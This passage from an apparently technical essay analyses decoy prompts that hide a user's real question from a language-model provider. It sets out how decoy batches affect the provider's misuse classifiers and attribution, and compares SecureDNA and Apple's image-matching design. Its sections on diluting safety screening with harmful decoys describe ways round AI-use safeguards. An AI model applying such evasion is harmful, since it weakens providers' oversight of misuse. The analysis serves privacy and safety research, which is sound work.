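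ConfusionPrompt reduces this number by splitting the question. A small model on the user's device turns it into three questions with one private detail each. Each needs only ten versions, for a total of 30. Another local model combines the answers to the three real questions. In tests, splitting reduced the bill by an average factor of 3.3 at μ = 1/10 and 18.2 at μ = 1/50. The method loses some accuracy. On a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, GPT-4o was right 79% of the time when asked directly and 73% through ConfusionPrompt.

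Mai and colleagues tested the decoys by training two fairly small models, BART-large and Qwen3.5-4B, to pick the real question out of a batch. As the decoys became more fluent, the models' accuracy fell towards random guessing. Mai and colleagues present the method as better than no protection, but not as a replacement for formal guarantees, and they leave stronger attackers to future work.

Fluency is also a weaker requirement than Li and colleagues' matched probabilities. A question about treating leprosy in Leeds can be fluent, but the provider knows that far more people there ask about diabetes. If the real question were about diabetes, and such questions were 50 times as common as each of nine fluent decoys, the provider could identify it with 85% confidence from the frequencies alone.

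### Decoys for research agents

Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) tested decoys in a different setting in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*. A research agent is a program that uses a language model to browse the web and write a report. Running the agent on the user's own computer keeps the prompt away from a model provider, but an internet service provider can still see which sites the agent visits. The agents in the study visited roughly 70 to 140 sites per question. A language model given five worked examples could often reconstruct the user's question from the list of sites.

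As a defence, a language model wrote decoy questions on related topics, and the agent researched them alongside the real one. A question about recognising depression and finding medical help for a friend might go with one comparing yoga and meditation for better sleep. Jeong and colleagues then scored how closely the attacker's reconstruction matched the real question, where 1 is a perfect match:

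| Decoys | Overall similarity | Same purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.415 | 0.770 |
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.610 |
| 3 | 0.210 | 0.645 |
| 5 | 0.175 | 0.565 |

Most of the benefit came from the first decoy. The test used only 20 questions, so the small differences between one, three and five decoys may be due to chance. Using five decoys meant researching six questions instead of one, and the attacker could still often work out the real question's purpose. The attacker's reconstructions were better when all the site visits were shuffled together than when each question's visits stayed in order.

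The researchers also tried to hide facts about the user by writing decoys for an invented person with different traits. This reduced the accuracy of guesses about the user's work by 24% and about demographic traits by 8%, but made no difference to guesses about behaviour. They reran the attack they had used without decoys, so an observer who first sorted the visits by topic might do better. Jeong and colleagues call such protection "meaningful but incomplete" and recommend hiding the traffic itself, for example with a VPN.

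### Repeated questions and writing style

Even perfect decoys can fail if the user asks about the same thing again. Suppose the patient's software draws eleven new decoy illnesses at random from a list of 359 for each question. If the patient asks about diabetes twice, there is a 71% chance that diabetes is the only illness in both sets. With three questions, the chance that it is the only illness in all three sets is about 99%. The software can prevent this by using the same eleven decoys every time the patient asks about diabetes, but it then has to recognise when differently worded questions concern the same illness.

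Conversations cause a similar problem, because if the user replies to only one of twelve answers, the provider knows which prompt was real. The software therefore has to write a believable reply to each of the other eleven, and keep doing so until the conversation ends.

A decoy can also stand out because it doesn't sound like the user. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) used over 175,000 real prompts to study whether a prompt's text could identify its author after a proxy had removed the account details, and concluded that relying on anonymity alone is risky. Clues in the text could also help a provider tell a user's own prompts from those a language model wrote. A decoy written from scratch has to imitate the user's style, whereas Prompt Obfuscation keeps that style in every copy by replacing only a few words.

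### The cost of each decoy

A user who pays by the token pays for every decoy and its answer, so hiding one prompt among k costs about k times as much as sending it alone. Privacy improves slowly as decoys are added. Reducing the provider's chance of a correct guess to 1% takes 100 prompts, and reducing it to one in a million takes a million. With encryption, adding one bit to the key can double an attacker's work with almost no extra work for the user.

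Small batches are nevertheless cheap compared with running a model on encrypted data. For the expected price of one prompt to Belfort's encrypted chatbot, a user could send the same model about 2,000 unencrypted prompts, though the provider could read all of them, including the real one. Mai and colleagues think decoys best suit organisations with strict privacy needs and money to spend, such as banks and hospitals. They also point out that chatbot subscribers pay a fixed fee however many questions they ask, but this helps only if the provider doesn't limit the number.

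### Why unusual prompts are hardest to hide

Decoys hide an age or a date well because many users could plausibly have sent any of the alternatives. An engineer's question about an experimental alloy has few plausible alternatives, and the model that writes the fakes may be weak in the subject. If the alloy's name is ten times as common in real prompts as the model estimates, seven fakes matched to that estimate would each be a tenth as common as the real prompt. A provider that knew the true frequencies would then have a 59% chance of guessing correctly. Li and colleagues recommend choosing or training a model that is strong in the user's field.

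Spelling mistakes cause similar trouble. The software has to find other phrases that are as unlikely as the misspelled one, and correctly spelled alternatives are usually too likely. Li and colleagues found more fakes after correcting the text with a tool based on ChatGPT. A user would need to do this on their own device, since sending the prompt to ChatGPT would reveal it.

Highly predictable phrases are also hard to hide. If the rest of a prompt makes one name 60% likely, no other name can be as likely, because the others share the remaining 40%. With ε = 0.1, a phrase that is 20% likely in its gap can have at most four matching fakes. To hide such a phrase better, the software would have to disguise the surrounding text as well, and the provider would then answer a different question.

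Li and colleagues let users set a minimum number of decoys. If the software can't find enough, it stops and warns the user before sending anything. This prevents accidental leaks, but people with unusual questions may have to either expose those questions or not ask them.

Soon after TrackMeNot appeared, critics also objected that the extension might send fake searches about drug use or bombings from the account of someone with no interest in either. According to Peddinti and Saxena, its developers replied that users could control the topics by choosing which news feeds it drew on. But a user who excludes fake searches about bombings has no decoys on that topic to hide a real one.

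## What a provider can learn by screening every prompt in a batch

A provider that receives a real prompt among seven decoys can refuse a harmful request without working out which prompt is real. It runs its classifier on all eight and refuses any that look harmful. The user gets no useful answer to a harmful real prompt, just as if it had arrived alone, and refusing a harmful decoy doesn't affect the user, who would not have read the answer.

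The classifier reads every prompt in full, so it is as accurate as before. A filter that catches 94.8% of harmful prompts sent alone should catch the same share in batches, and a harmless real prompt still has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly refused. The provider also sees its own flags, so it would notice if the filter stopped working, whereas the operator of an encrypted gate would not. Even in Li and colleagues' full system, which keeps the prompts in sealed hardware, the provider could screen the answers, though less reliably without the questions.

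A provider that finds a harmful prompt in a batch knows which account sent it, but can't be sure the user wrote it, because the user's software may have generated it as a decoy. How much doubt this creates depends mostly on how often decoys are harmful.

### The chance that a lone harmful prompt is the real one

Suppose that exactly one of the k prompts in a batch is harmful. Let r be the share of real prompts that are harmful, and let d now stand for the share of decoys that are harmful, rather than for the detection rate. There are two ways for such a batch to come about:

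1. The real prompt is harmful and all k − 1 decoys are harmless. The probability of this is r(1 − d)^(k−1).
2. The real prompt is harmless and exactly one decoy is harmful. The probability of this is (1 − r)(k − 1)d(1 − d)^(k−2).

Dividing the first probability by the sum of both, and cancelling what they have in common, gives the chance that the harmful prompt is the real one:

r(1 − d) / [r(1 − d) + (1 − r)(k − 1)d].

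This assumes that the software picks each decoy independently of the real prompt and that nothing else gives the real prompt away. With eight prompts in a batch and 1 real prompt in 10,000 harmful, the results are:

| Share of decoys that are harmful | Chance that a lone harmful prompt is real |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 93% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% |
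| 1 in 8 | 0.01% |

If decoys are harmful exactly as often as real prompts, each of the eight prompts in a batch is equally likely to be the real one, as k-anonymity requires. But if decoys are never harmful, any harmful prompt must be the user's own, so screening exposes the users who ask for something harmful while everyone else's prompts stay hidden.

Even 12.5% is 1,250 times the base rate, so the provider has learned a good deal about the user. Finding a single harmful prompt in a batch leaves the provider's estimate unchanged only if d = 1/k, so with batches of eight, one decoy in eight would have to be harmful.

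The browser extension TrackMeNot has been near both ends of this table. Security writer Bruce Schneier's 2006 blog post *TrackMeNot* describes an early version that searched for a random pair of words from a list of 1,673 every 12 seconds, or 2,400 times in a working day. At least eight of the words concerned bombs, so about 23 fake searches a day would have included one. According to TrackMeNot's *frequently asked questions*, the extension now avoids phrases that the US Department of Homeland Security monitors as possible signs of crime or terrorism, unless the user changes the setting. With that default, a search containing one of the phrases almost certainly came from the user. Schneier also objected that ten thousand other searches won't help a user if the government wants to know who searched for al Qaeda recruitment centres, and this objection applies in full under the default setting.

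Decoys written by a language model are probably clean as well, even if nobody intends it, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests is unlikely to write them as decoys.

### When the classifier makes mistakes

The table assumes that the provider can tell for certain which prompts are harmful. Take instead the classifier from the first worked example, which catches every harmful prompt and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Among a million batches of eight, with 1 in 10,000 real prompts and 1 in 10,000 decoys harmful, it flags about 8,800 batches:

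- 100 have a harmful real prompt.
- About 700 have a harmless real prompt and a harmful decoy.
- About 8,000 contain nothing harmful.

With decoys, only 1.1% of flagged batches come from a user who wanted something harmful, compared with 9% of flagged prompts when there are no decoys. About 9% of the flagged batches do contain a harmful prompt, so a flag is as reliable a sign of a harmful prompt as it is without decoys, but about eight times less reliable as a sign that the user wanted something harmful.

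At this stage, clean decoys seem almost as protective as decoys that are harmful as often as real prompts. Clean decoys sometimes set off false flags too, so only about 1.2% of flagged batches would have a harmful real prompt. Suppose, as before, that a reviewer or stronger classifier then checks the flags, keeping 95% of the correct ones and discarding 99% of the wrong ones. With clean decoys, about 175 batches remain, and 54% of them have a harmful real prompt. With decoys that are harmful as often as real prompts, about 840 remain, and the share is 11%. Further review can't raise that share much above 12.5%, because most of the remaining flags correctly identify harmful decoys.

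Clean decoys can also expose innocent people. If the user's software discards any decoy that a filter like the provider's would flag, almost every flagged prompt is a real one. The provider gets about 1,100 flags per million batches, and 1,000 of them identify a harmless real prompt that the decoys were supposed to hide.

### Decoys drawn from the population

The simplest way to make decoys harmful as often as real prompts is to use other people's real prompts as decoys. Grant Gould proposed this for web searches in a comment on Schneier's post. He pointed out that it would spread incriminating searches over many users and raise the false-positive rate, which is usually what limits this kind of data mining.

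The innocent users pay for this. Let h be the share of batches with a harmless real prompt that nevertheless contain a harmful decoy. If a batch contains anything harmful, the chance that the real prompt is harmful is

r / [r + (1 − r)h].

For a given r, the only way to lower this chance is to raise h. If 1 in 10,000 real prompts is harmful, lowering the chance to 1% requires a harmful decoy in about 1% of innocent users' batches. Drawing seven decoys from the population puts a harmful decoy in only 0.07% of those batches, but someone who sends 1,000 batches still has a 50% chance of having sent at least one.

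*t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) describes a similar effect in published medical tables. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 people have tested positive for a virus, and that the table places somebody in a group with equal numbers of positive and negative results. The group is as varied as it could be, but it raises a reader's estimate of the chance that this person is positive from 1% to 50%. Similarly, a batch with one harmful prompt in eight raises the provider's estimate of the chance that the real prompt is harmful from 0.01% to 12.5%. The paper's remedy, t-closeness, requires each group to have nearly the same mix of values as the whole table. A batch with one harmful prompt would match the population's mix only if it contained about 10,000 prompts.

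The same paper notes that a false disclosure can also do harm, because people act on false beliefs. In the worked example, 700 innocent users per million batches face this risk, seven for every user who did ask for something harmful.

### Decoys that share the real prompt's task

Many current designs make decoys by altering the real prompt instead of drawing them from the population. Li and colleagues' Prompt Obfuscation keeps the prompt's wording and replaces only the sensitive phrases. *SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for many users at once. It divides each prompt into a generic instruction and private attributes. In a request for career suggestions for someone working in cybersecurity, for example, only the word "cybersecurity" is private. An intermediary, the noise sampler, groups requests that have the same instruction, adds versions with other attributes,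 and sends the provider a shuffled mixture without names. Because users with the same instruction share decoys, and the provider answers identical prompts only once, this costs up to five times less than giving each user separate decoys.

If a prompt is harmful because of its instruction, replacing the details doesn't make it harmless. Someone who asks for help breaking into one company's network, and adds seven decoys that differ only in the company named, has sent eight harmful prompts. The provider can conclude that the user wants to break into a company's network without knowing which one. The formula for a lone harmful prompt doesn't apply here, because these decoys are harmful exactly when the real prompt is.

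Researchers who study published tables call this the homogeneity problem. It gave away the neighbour's diagnosis when all five matching hospital records listed HIV, and it can happen by chance even in a table with varied values. In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues consider 60,000 records in groups of five, with three possible values for the sensitive attribute. If the values are equally common and unrelated to anything else in the table, about one group in 81 will have the same value throughout, which reveals that value for about 740 people. When decoys share the real prompt's task, every batch is uniform in this way, because the software copies the task on purpose.

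Such decoys could even make the provider's flags more reliable than they would be without decoys. If the classifier's errors on the eight versions were independent, a harmless batch would get two or more false flags only about 28 times in a million, while a harmful batch would get eight correct flags. If the provider acted only on batches with at least two flags, about 78% of them would then have a harmful real prompt. In practice, a classifier that misjudges one version will probably misjudge the others for the same reason. If it always did, the share would be 9%, the same as without decoys, so the true figure lies between 9% and 78%.

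The changed details still matter to an investigation. A provider that wanted to warn the threatened company would have eight names and no good way to choose between them. It could warn all eight, but seven of the warnings would be false alarms, and if the decoys named people rather than companies, those alarms might frighten them.

In other cases, a question about why a virus culture keeps failing may be acceptable for one virus and restricted for another. If a student asks about a harmless virus, the software might create seven decoys by substituting the names of other viruses. If one in ten of the plausible alternatives is restricted, there is a 52% chance that the batch contains a restricted question. The filter would then flag about half of biologists' batches but hardly any from people asking for recipes.

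The decoys that Jeong and colleagues tested for research agents keep the topic of the real prompt but change its framing or intent. If the real prompt is harmful, its decoys may well be harmless. It would then be the only harmful prompt in a batch on the same topic, and the provider could attribute it to the user almost as easily as with clean decoys.

SharedRequest complicates attribution further because the provider reads complete prompts but can't tell who sent them or which are decoys. The noise sampler receives each user's instruction but can't read the private attributes, which the user encrypts for the provider. The sampler could recognise harm in an instruction and identify the user by itself, but only the provider can recognise harm in an attribute, and it would need the sampler's help to trace it to a user. Mai and colleagues' privacy guarantee assumes that the two do not collude,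 so such help would break the assumption that protects every other user.

### When every batch contains something harmful

Machanavajjhala and colleagues address homogeneity with ℓ-diversity, which requires the sensitive values in each group to be well represented. In its simplest version, each group must contain at least ℓ different sensitive values. Harmfulness has only two values, so a diverse set of prompts would have to include at least one harmful and one harmless prompt.

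There aren't enough harmful prompts to put one in every batch unless the batches are very large. In the *t-Closeness* paper's virus test example, 10,000 records with 100 positive results can form at most 100 groups that each contain both results. Similarly, a million prompts with 100 harmful ones could form at most 100 batches that each contain a harmful prompt, so the batches would average at least 10,000 prompts. Smaller batches would need made-up harmful prompts as decoys.

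In the limit case, every batch contains something harmful, and the number of harmful prompts doesn't depend on the real one. The provider then flags every batch, so a flag carries no information about the user, which is the same result as for a server that can't see the prompts at all. These are the outcomes for batches of eight with a perfect classifier and 1 harmful real prompt in 10,000:

| Decoys | Chance that the real prompt is harmful, if anything in the batch is | Batches with a harmless real prompt that contain something harmful |
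|---|---|---|
| Never harmful | 100% | None |
| Drawn from the population | 12.5% | 0.07% |
| Same harmful or harmless task as the real prompt | 100% | None |
| Something harmful in every batch | 0.01% | All |

The provider can still refuse harmful prompts in all four rows. Even in the last row, it reads each harmful prompt and can decline to answer it, so the user gains deniability but no answer. The provider also knows that the account is sending harmful prompts in every batch. It can't tell why, but it could reasonably decide not to serve anyone who does this. Few honest users would want such a scheme, since it would put harmful requests under their names every time they asked anything.

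### Deniability over time

A 2010 talk on the browser extension *TrackMeNot* described the extension's purpose as giving everyone reasonable doubt. Any search might be artificial, so nobody can be sure that a user made it. This works best for a single search, because the doubt shrinks as similar searches accumulate.

Suppose an account sends 20 batches of eight prompts, with decoys drawn from the population, and the provider uses the classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts. On average, about 0.2 batches will be flagged if the account is honest, and at least 10 if half its real prompts are harmful. If errors are independent, the chance of five or more flagged batches is less than one in a million for the honest account and more than 99% for the other.

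The provider can identify a likely heavy misuser in fewer than 20 batches. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 misuses the model this heavily and the rest are honest. A heavy misuser's batch is about 58 times as likely to be flagged as an honest account's. After two flagged batches in a row, the chance that the account belongs to a heavy misuser is about 25%, and after three it is about 95%.

Someone who asks for something harmful only once in 20 prompts is harder to find. Their account would average 1.2 flags over 20 batches, which an honest account could easily get by chance. Over 200 batches it would average about 12, compared with fewer than two for an honest account. Decoys drawn from the population therefore delay attribution for people who keep asking. They protect someone who asks once and never returns, and one answer may be enough for some kinds of misuse.

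*Plausible Deniability in Web Search* (Mac Aonghusa and Leith, 2017) reports a similar pattern in experiments with Google. The researchers treated deniability as lost once a user was more likely than not to be interested in a sensitive topic, such as cancer or bankruptcy. Since they couldn't see inside the search engine, they inserted fixed test searches and used the adverts that came back to estimate what it had learned. Without an effective defence, three to five revealing searches were enough for a user to lose deniability on every topic tested. Random fake searches, even in large numbers, gave little or no protection over the longer term, though they gave some to an isolated search.

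In their tests, steering the search engine towards a different topic that advertisers also cared about did work as a defence. It probably wouldn't work against misuse screening. An advertising system has to choose which interest to serve, so a strong false interest can displace a real one. A misuse monitor counts harmful prompts, and adding harmless prompts on another subject doesn't reduce that count.

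The provider's existing knowledge about an account has the same effect as earlier flags. If 1 in 200 real prompts from accounts opened with stolen payment cards is harmful, but still only 1 in 10,000 of their decoys is, a lone harmful prompt in a batch of eight from such an account has an 88% chance of being real, compared with 12.5% for an average account.

Repeated false flags can also reveal which of an honest specialist's prompts are real and which are decoys. If a classifier kept flagging a toxicologist's questions by mistake, a reviewer would notice that the flagged prompts were all about poisons, while the rest of her batches covered unrelated topics such as football and tax. The reviewer might well clear her of misuse, but would still have learned which prompts were hers.

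TrackMeNot's developers seem to accept that decoys offer little protection against someone already looking at a particular person. They write on their website, in answer to a question about whether the extension makes criminals harder to catch, that it probably wouldn't affect a targeted search of one person's activity but might hinder "fishing expeditions" through everybody's.

### How a provider might respond

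Refusing only the flagged prompt disrupts honest users the least. If the classifier wrongly flags a decoy, the user loses nothing, because the software would have discarded that answer anyway. Most of the burden falls on the provider, which has to screen eight prompts for every useful answer. If it reviews its flags, its reviewers also have eight times as many to read.

A provider could instead refuse the whole batch when any prompt in it is flagged. With decoys drawn from the population, an honest user would be refused an answer to their real prompt about 0.87% of the time instead of 0.1%. For someone who sends 20 batches a day, that means a wrongful refusal about every six days instead of every 50. The provider would gain almost nothing, since it can already refuse the harmful prompts one by one.

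Refusing the whole batch makes more sense when the decoys share the real prompt's task, because if one version is harmful, the others probably are too. A classifier that misses the real prompt may still catch one of the decoys. But SharedRequest mixes in other people's real prompts, so refusing the whole batch would also block users who only happened to send a prompt at the same time.

Neither kind of refusal stops a user from trying again. To prevent that, the provider can hold users responsible for every prompt they send, regardless of which one was real. Anthropic's consumer terms already make users responsible for all activity under their accounts, with no exception for requests generated by software.

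Providers also enforce their rules by counting flagged requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk threshold gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. If a developer gives each user a safety identifier, OpenAI can block that user alone, but it currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary limits for accounts that pass a threshold of suspicious activity, and acknowledges that OpenAI's systems may flag legitimate security research.

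Under such a rule, claiming that a harmful prompt was a decoy doesn't prevent a ban, even for an honest user whose software picked it. If the provider punished every account that sent a truly harmful prompt, and decoys were drawn from the population, seven out of eight punishments would fall on people who had asked for nothing harmful. Waiting for several flags would spare most of them, but the provider would need a higher threshold for decoy users than for ordinary accounts. An honest user who sends decoys can expect about nine flagged batches in 1,000, compared with one flagged prompt in 1,000 without decoys, so with the ordinary threshold the provider would ban decoy users far too readily.

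Holding users answerable for every prompt would also change which decoys they use. They would have a strong reason to choose software that never sends harmful decoys. With such software, harmful real prompts are easy to attribute, so a provider could recover much of its ability to attribute misuse without learning to recognise decoys. TrackMeNot's default list of phrases to avoid suggests that developers might exclude harmful decoys without much pressure.

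For most people, clean decoys would work as well as any others. They would not protect people whose legitimate questions resemble harmful ones, such as virologists, security researchers and journalists who write about weapons. Their real prompts would stand out because nobody else's software would send similar decoys.

These are also the people whom filters most often refuse by mistake. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* acknowledges that the company's weapons filters sometimes block legitimate requests. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says an extra check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule, and invites people whose harmless requests are repeatedly blocked to contact support with a short description of the task and, if they have it, the request's ID. A user who had hidden the request among decoys would have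 to tell OpenAI which one was real.

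## Matching hidden requests against a list of known dangers

Two real designs screen material that the screener can't read. They compare it with a fixed list and reveal only the matches. SecureDNA, which checks orders for synthetic DNA, has been running since late 2022. Apple announced a system for finding known child-abuse images in August 2021 but abandoned it before launch.

### Checking DNA orders with a hidden key

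Laboratories order custom DNA by sending a sequence to a company that builds it. A few sequences are dangerous, so the companies need to check each order against a list of hazards. The orders may contain trade secrets, and parts of the list could help someone planning harm. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes how SecureDNA hides the orders from the screening service and the list from the companies.

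SecureDNA uses an oblivious pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn an input into a code that looks random to anyone without the key. In the oblivious version, whoever holds the key applies it without seeing the input, and the party that supplies the input gets the code without learning the key. SecureDNA splits its key among several keyservers, and a set number of them must cooperate to use it.

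The DNA company's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and codes each one. Here is the procedure with very small numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 23:

1. The software converts a piece of DNA into a number, say 2.
2. It picks a random secret exponent, say 3, and sends 2³ = 8 to the keyservers.
3. Two keyservers hold the key shares 10 and 6. One returns 8¹⁰, which leaves 3, and the other returns 8⁶, which leaves 13.
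4. The software multiplies the replies and gets 39, which leaves 16. It then cancels its own exponent by computing 16⁴, which leaves 9.
5. It sends 9 to a database server, which looks for 9 among the coded hazards and reports whether it is there.

The powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so raising a number to the third power and then the fourth returns the original number. The key shares add up to 16, which is equivalent to 5, and 2⁵ = 32 does leave a remainder of 9. The software has therefore applied the key without learning it. The list's curator encodes every hazard with the same key, so matching pieces get the same code.

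The keyservers receive only the 8. The random exponent was equally likely to turn any piece into any of ten numbers, so the 8 reveals nothing about the original piece. The database server gets more information, because the same piece always produces the same code until the key changes. It can't reverse a code without the key, but it can detect when two orders have a piece in common.

### Who learns of a match

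The DNA company reads the whole order, since it has to make the DNA, and it learns which pieces matched. The database server learns which entry matched and whose certificate came with the query, and it counts matches per certificate to spot unusual patterns. Beyond the verdict, the server learns little else about the order, though it does learn about repeated pieces.

SecureDNA limits how many queries each company can make, to stop anyone from discovering its list of hazards by testing guesses. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romano and colleagues (2025) found that the servers could not reliably verify who was querying them, which weakened these limits. SecureDNA fixed the authentication in version 1.1.0. Its team told the researchers that its main defence was monitoring. The monitoring software is unpublished, so outsiders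 can't fully assess how well the list is protected. The team also considers keeping the list secret less important than keeping customers' requests secret, because public documents already describe most known hazards.

A match can come from a legitimate order, because vaccine researchers also need dangerous sequences. A biosafety officer can sign an exemption token that lists the sequences a laboratory may order. The customer submits the token with a one-time code from a security device, and the database server reports that a sequence is on the list of known dangers but exempt. The system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact of each exempted order.

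The token reveals to the database server which hazards the laboratory may work with. The credentials that Camenisch and colleagues designed would hide this information but also make it hard to notify the right people.

SecureDNA's developers tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made. The system denied 0.41% of this material, with no chance matches to unrelated DNA. Even a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, screened over 100 letters per second on each processor core, so it could check a 10,000-letter order in under two minutes.

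The error rate is low partly because the curators compare every candidate entry with public databases of harmless DNA and delete any that match. Most orders contain sequences already in such databases, so this prevents most false alarms. The developers estimate that the list could grow to 10¹⁴ entries and still cause only about one false alarm a month by chance.

### Apple's vouchers

Apple planned to check photos uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online storage service. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* describes how the plan divided the work between the user's device and Apple's servers. The device would compute a perceptual hash of each photo, a short fingerprint that stays the same if someone resizes or re-encodes the image. The system would then compare this hash with the hashes of known abuse images.

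The comparison used private set intersection, in which two parties find out which items their private sets have in common and learn nothing else about each other's items. A talk hosted by NIST, the US standards agency, shows how to build this from an oblivious pseudorandom function: the parties code their items under the same key and compare the codes. Apple needed a version in which the device never received an answer, because users could otherwise have discovered what was on the list by testing photos. Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021), in *The Apple PSI System*, describe the protocol:

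1. Apple codes the listed fingerprints with a secret key and puts them in a table, which it sends to every device as part of the operating system.
2. For each photo, the device looks up the places in the table where the photo's fingerprint would be if it were listed. It uses what it finds there to make an encryption key. Apple can compute the same key only if the photo is on the list, and the device can't tell whether it is.
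3. The device uploads a "safety voucher" with the photo. The voucher contains a low-resolution copy of the photo, encrypted with a second key that is the same for the whole account. It also contains one share of that second key, encrypted with the first.
4. Once Apple can decrypt the shares from more than 30 matching photos, it can reconstruct the second key and view the low-resolution copies of those photos, but no others.

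The shares work like points on a line. To split the number 7 so that any two shares reveal it, you can pick a random slope, say 3, and hand out points on the line 7 + 3x, such as (1, 10) and (2, 13). Two points determine the line and therefore its value at x = 0, which is 7, but a single point could lie on a line with any value there. Apple's version used curves that take 31 points to determine. SecureDNA divides its key among the keyservers in a similar way.

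Apple could have counted an account's matches without opening any vouchers. To prevent this, the device would also send synthetic vouchers, which looked like matches but contained random shares. *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2021) gives the example of an account with 25 real matches and 70 synthetic ones, where Apple would see 95 apparent matches without knowing how many were real. Once an account had more than 30 real matches, an algorithm could separate them from the synthetic ones, because only the real shares lie on the same curve.

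Synthetic vouchers would therefore stop protecting an account at a fixed threshold, whereas the doubt that decoy prompts create fades gradually.

According to Bhowmick and colleagues, Apple's servers could identify which vouchers were apparent matches even below the threshold. In an account with 10,000 photos and 95 apparent matches, this would reveal that the other 9,905 were not on the list. Apple (2021) therefore slightly overstated the system's privacy when it said, in a security review published with the plan, that its servers would learn nothing about a user's photos below the threshold.

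### One account in a trillion

Apple tested the fingerprints on 100 million photos that were not abuse images and found three false matches. At that rate, a billion accounts with 10,000 photos each would produce about 300,000 false matches, so reporting people after a single match would have led to many false reports. Apple set the threshold at 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion, even if false matches were over 30 times as common as in its test.

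If errors are independent, even an account with five million photos would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching 30 false matches at Apple's pessimistic rate of one per million photos. But people often take many nearly identical photos of the same thing, and a fingerprint designed to ignore small changes could falsely match all of them to the same listed image.

The figure also doesn't cover deliberate false matches. Outsiders soon extracted a version of Apple's fingerprinting program from its phones and created images with matching fingerprints. Apple planned to check matches with a second fingerprint, kept secret on its servers, and then have a person review the low-resolution copies before reporting anyone.

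### The dispute over the list

The cryptography ensured that Apple could read only matching photos, but it did not limit what Apple could match. Eric Rescorla pointed out on his blog, Educated Guesswork, that the system treated the listed items as just images. Apple could have used it to find everyone with a copy of a particular digital artwork.

Apple's main safeguard was to include only fingerprints that child-safety organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions had supplied. It would publish a short code identifying each version of the list, so users could check that they all had the same one. Outside auditors could confirm that Apple had added nothing. Apple also promised to refuse any request to add other kinds of image, and said its reviewers would not report photos that weren't abuse images.

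In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) replied that these safeguards depended on Apple being able and willing to resist governments. Apple had already moved Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Two governments could also cooperate to put the same image on both lists. Abelson and colleagues added that Apple could easily lower the threshold or extend the scanning to photos people never uploaded.

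The audit would not have caught an image that both organisations had wrongly supplied, because the auditors would have compared lists of fingerprints without seeing the images themselves. Only Apple's reviewers could have noticed such an image. By then, Apple would have known which accounts held it, and a government could have demanded the account holders' names.

Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). Sarah Gardner, who led a child-safety campaign called the Heat Initiative and had admired the plan, later asked the company why. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, agreed in his reply with much of what Apple's critics had said in 2021. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023) reports that he called the plan "not practically possible to implement" without endangering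 users' security and privacy. AppleInsider's *Apple provides detailed reasoning behind abandoning iPhone CSAM detection* quotes him as writing that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

Their objection to scanning on a person's own phone wouldn't apply to an encrypted classifier on a provider's servers, but their objection about who controls the list would still apply.

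### What the two designs have in common

Both designs use a narrow list and a threshold, though the thresholds serve different purposes. Their developers stated in advance what a match would reveal, and someone outside the operator has a way to check the list.

| | SecureDNA | Apple's plan |
|---|---|---|
| What is on the list | Dangerous DNA sequences, largely from government control lists, and predicted variants | Fingerprints of known abuse images from organisations in at least two jurisdictions |
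| What the operator learns | Which entry matched, and which company sent the query | Low-resolution copies of matching photos, once there are more than 30 |
| What the threshold applies to | Keyservers that must cooperate to use the key | Matches in one account |
| Who can check the list | Users, who can see what a denied order matched | Child-safety organisations and outside auditors |

SecureDNA tells users which hazard caused a denial, so they can dispute a mistaken entry. Disputes would be harder if the list contained secret entries, which the developers are considering for newly discovered hazards. They suggest that only the researcher who reported such a hazard and one curator might know what it was. A bad secret entry would block legitimate orders, but it would do less damage than a bad entry on Apple's list, which could have exposed people's private photos.

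### Why exact matching fails for prompts

A prompt is harmful because of what it asks for, and people can ask for the same thing in many ways. If each word in a 20-word request could be any of three interchangeable words, the request would have about 3.5 billion versions, not counting reorderings or translations. A list of known harmful prompts would miss nearly all of them.

SecureDNA has a milder version of this problem, because most DNA orders today resemble known sequences, whereas people rarely word a long request exactly as someone else has. Its curators add predicted variants of the listed sequences, but the developers expect AI protein design to make screening gradually less effective, since a newly designed sequence can have the same function as a listed one without resembling it.

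Exact matching could still help with the parts of a prompt that have a fixed form. OpenAI already compares uploaded images with fingerprints of known abuse images, and a provider that ran its model on encrypted prompts could check any DNA sequences in them against a hazard list. SecureDNA's developers suggest that companies could offer protein-design tools only as online services and log hazardous designs, so that SecureDNA could add them to its list.

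Matching single words would catch more requests but also flag far more innocent people. Abelson and colleagues report that Europol, the European police agency, scanned text for about 5,000 words, including slang for drugs and guns. They warn that scanning everyone's messages with such a list would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers. A list that included Albanian slang but had barely been tested on ordinary Albanian might also wrongly flag many Albanian speakers.

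### Approximate matching and its errors

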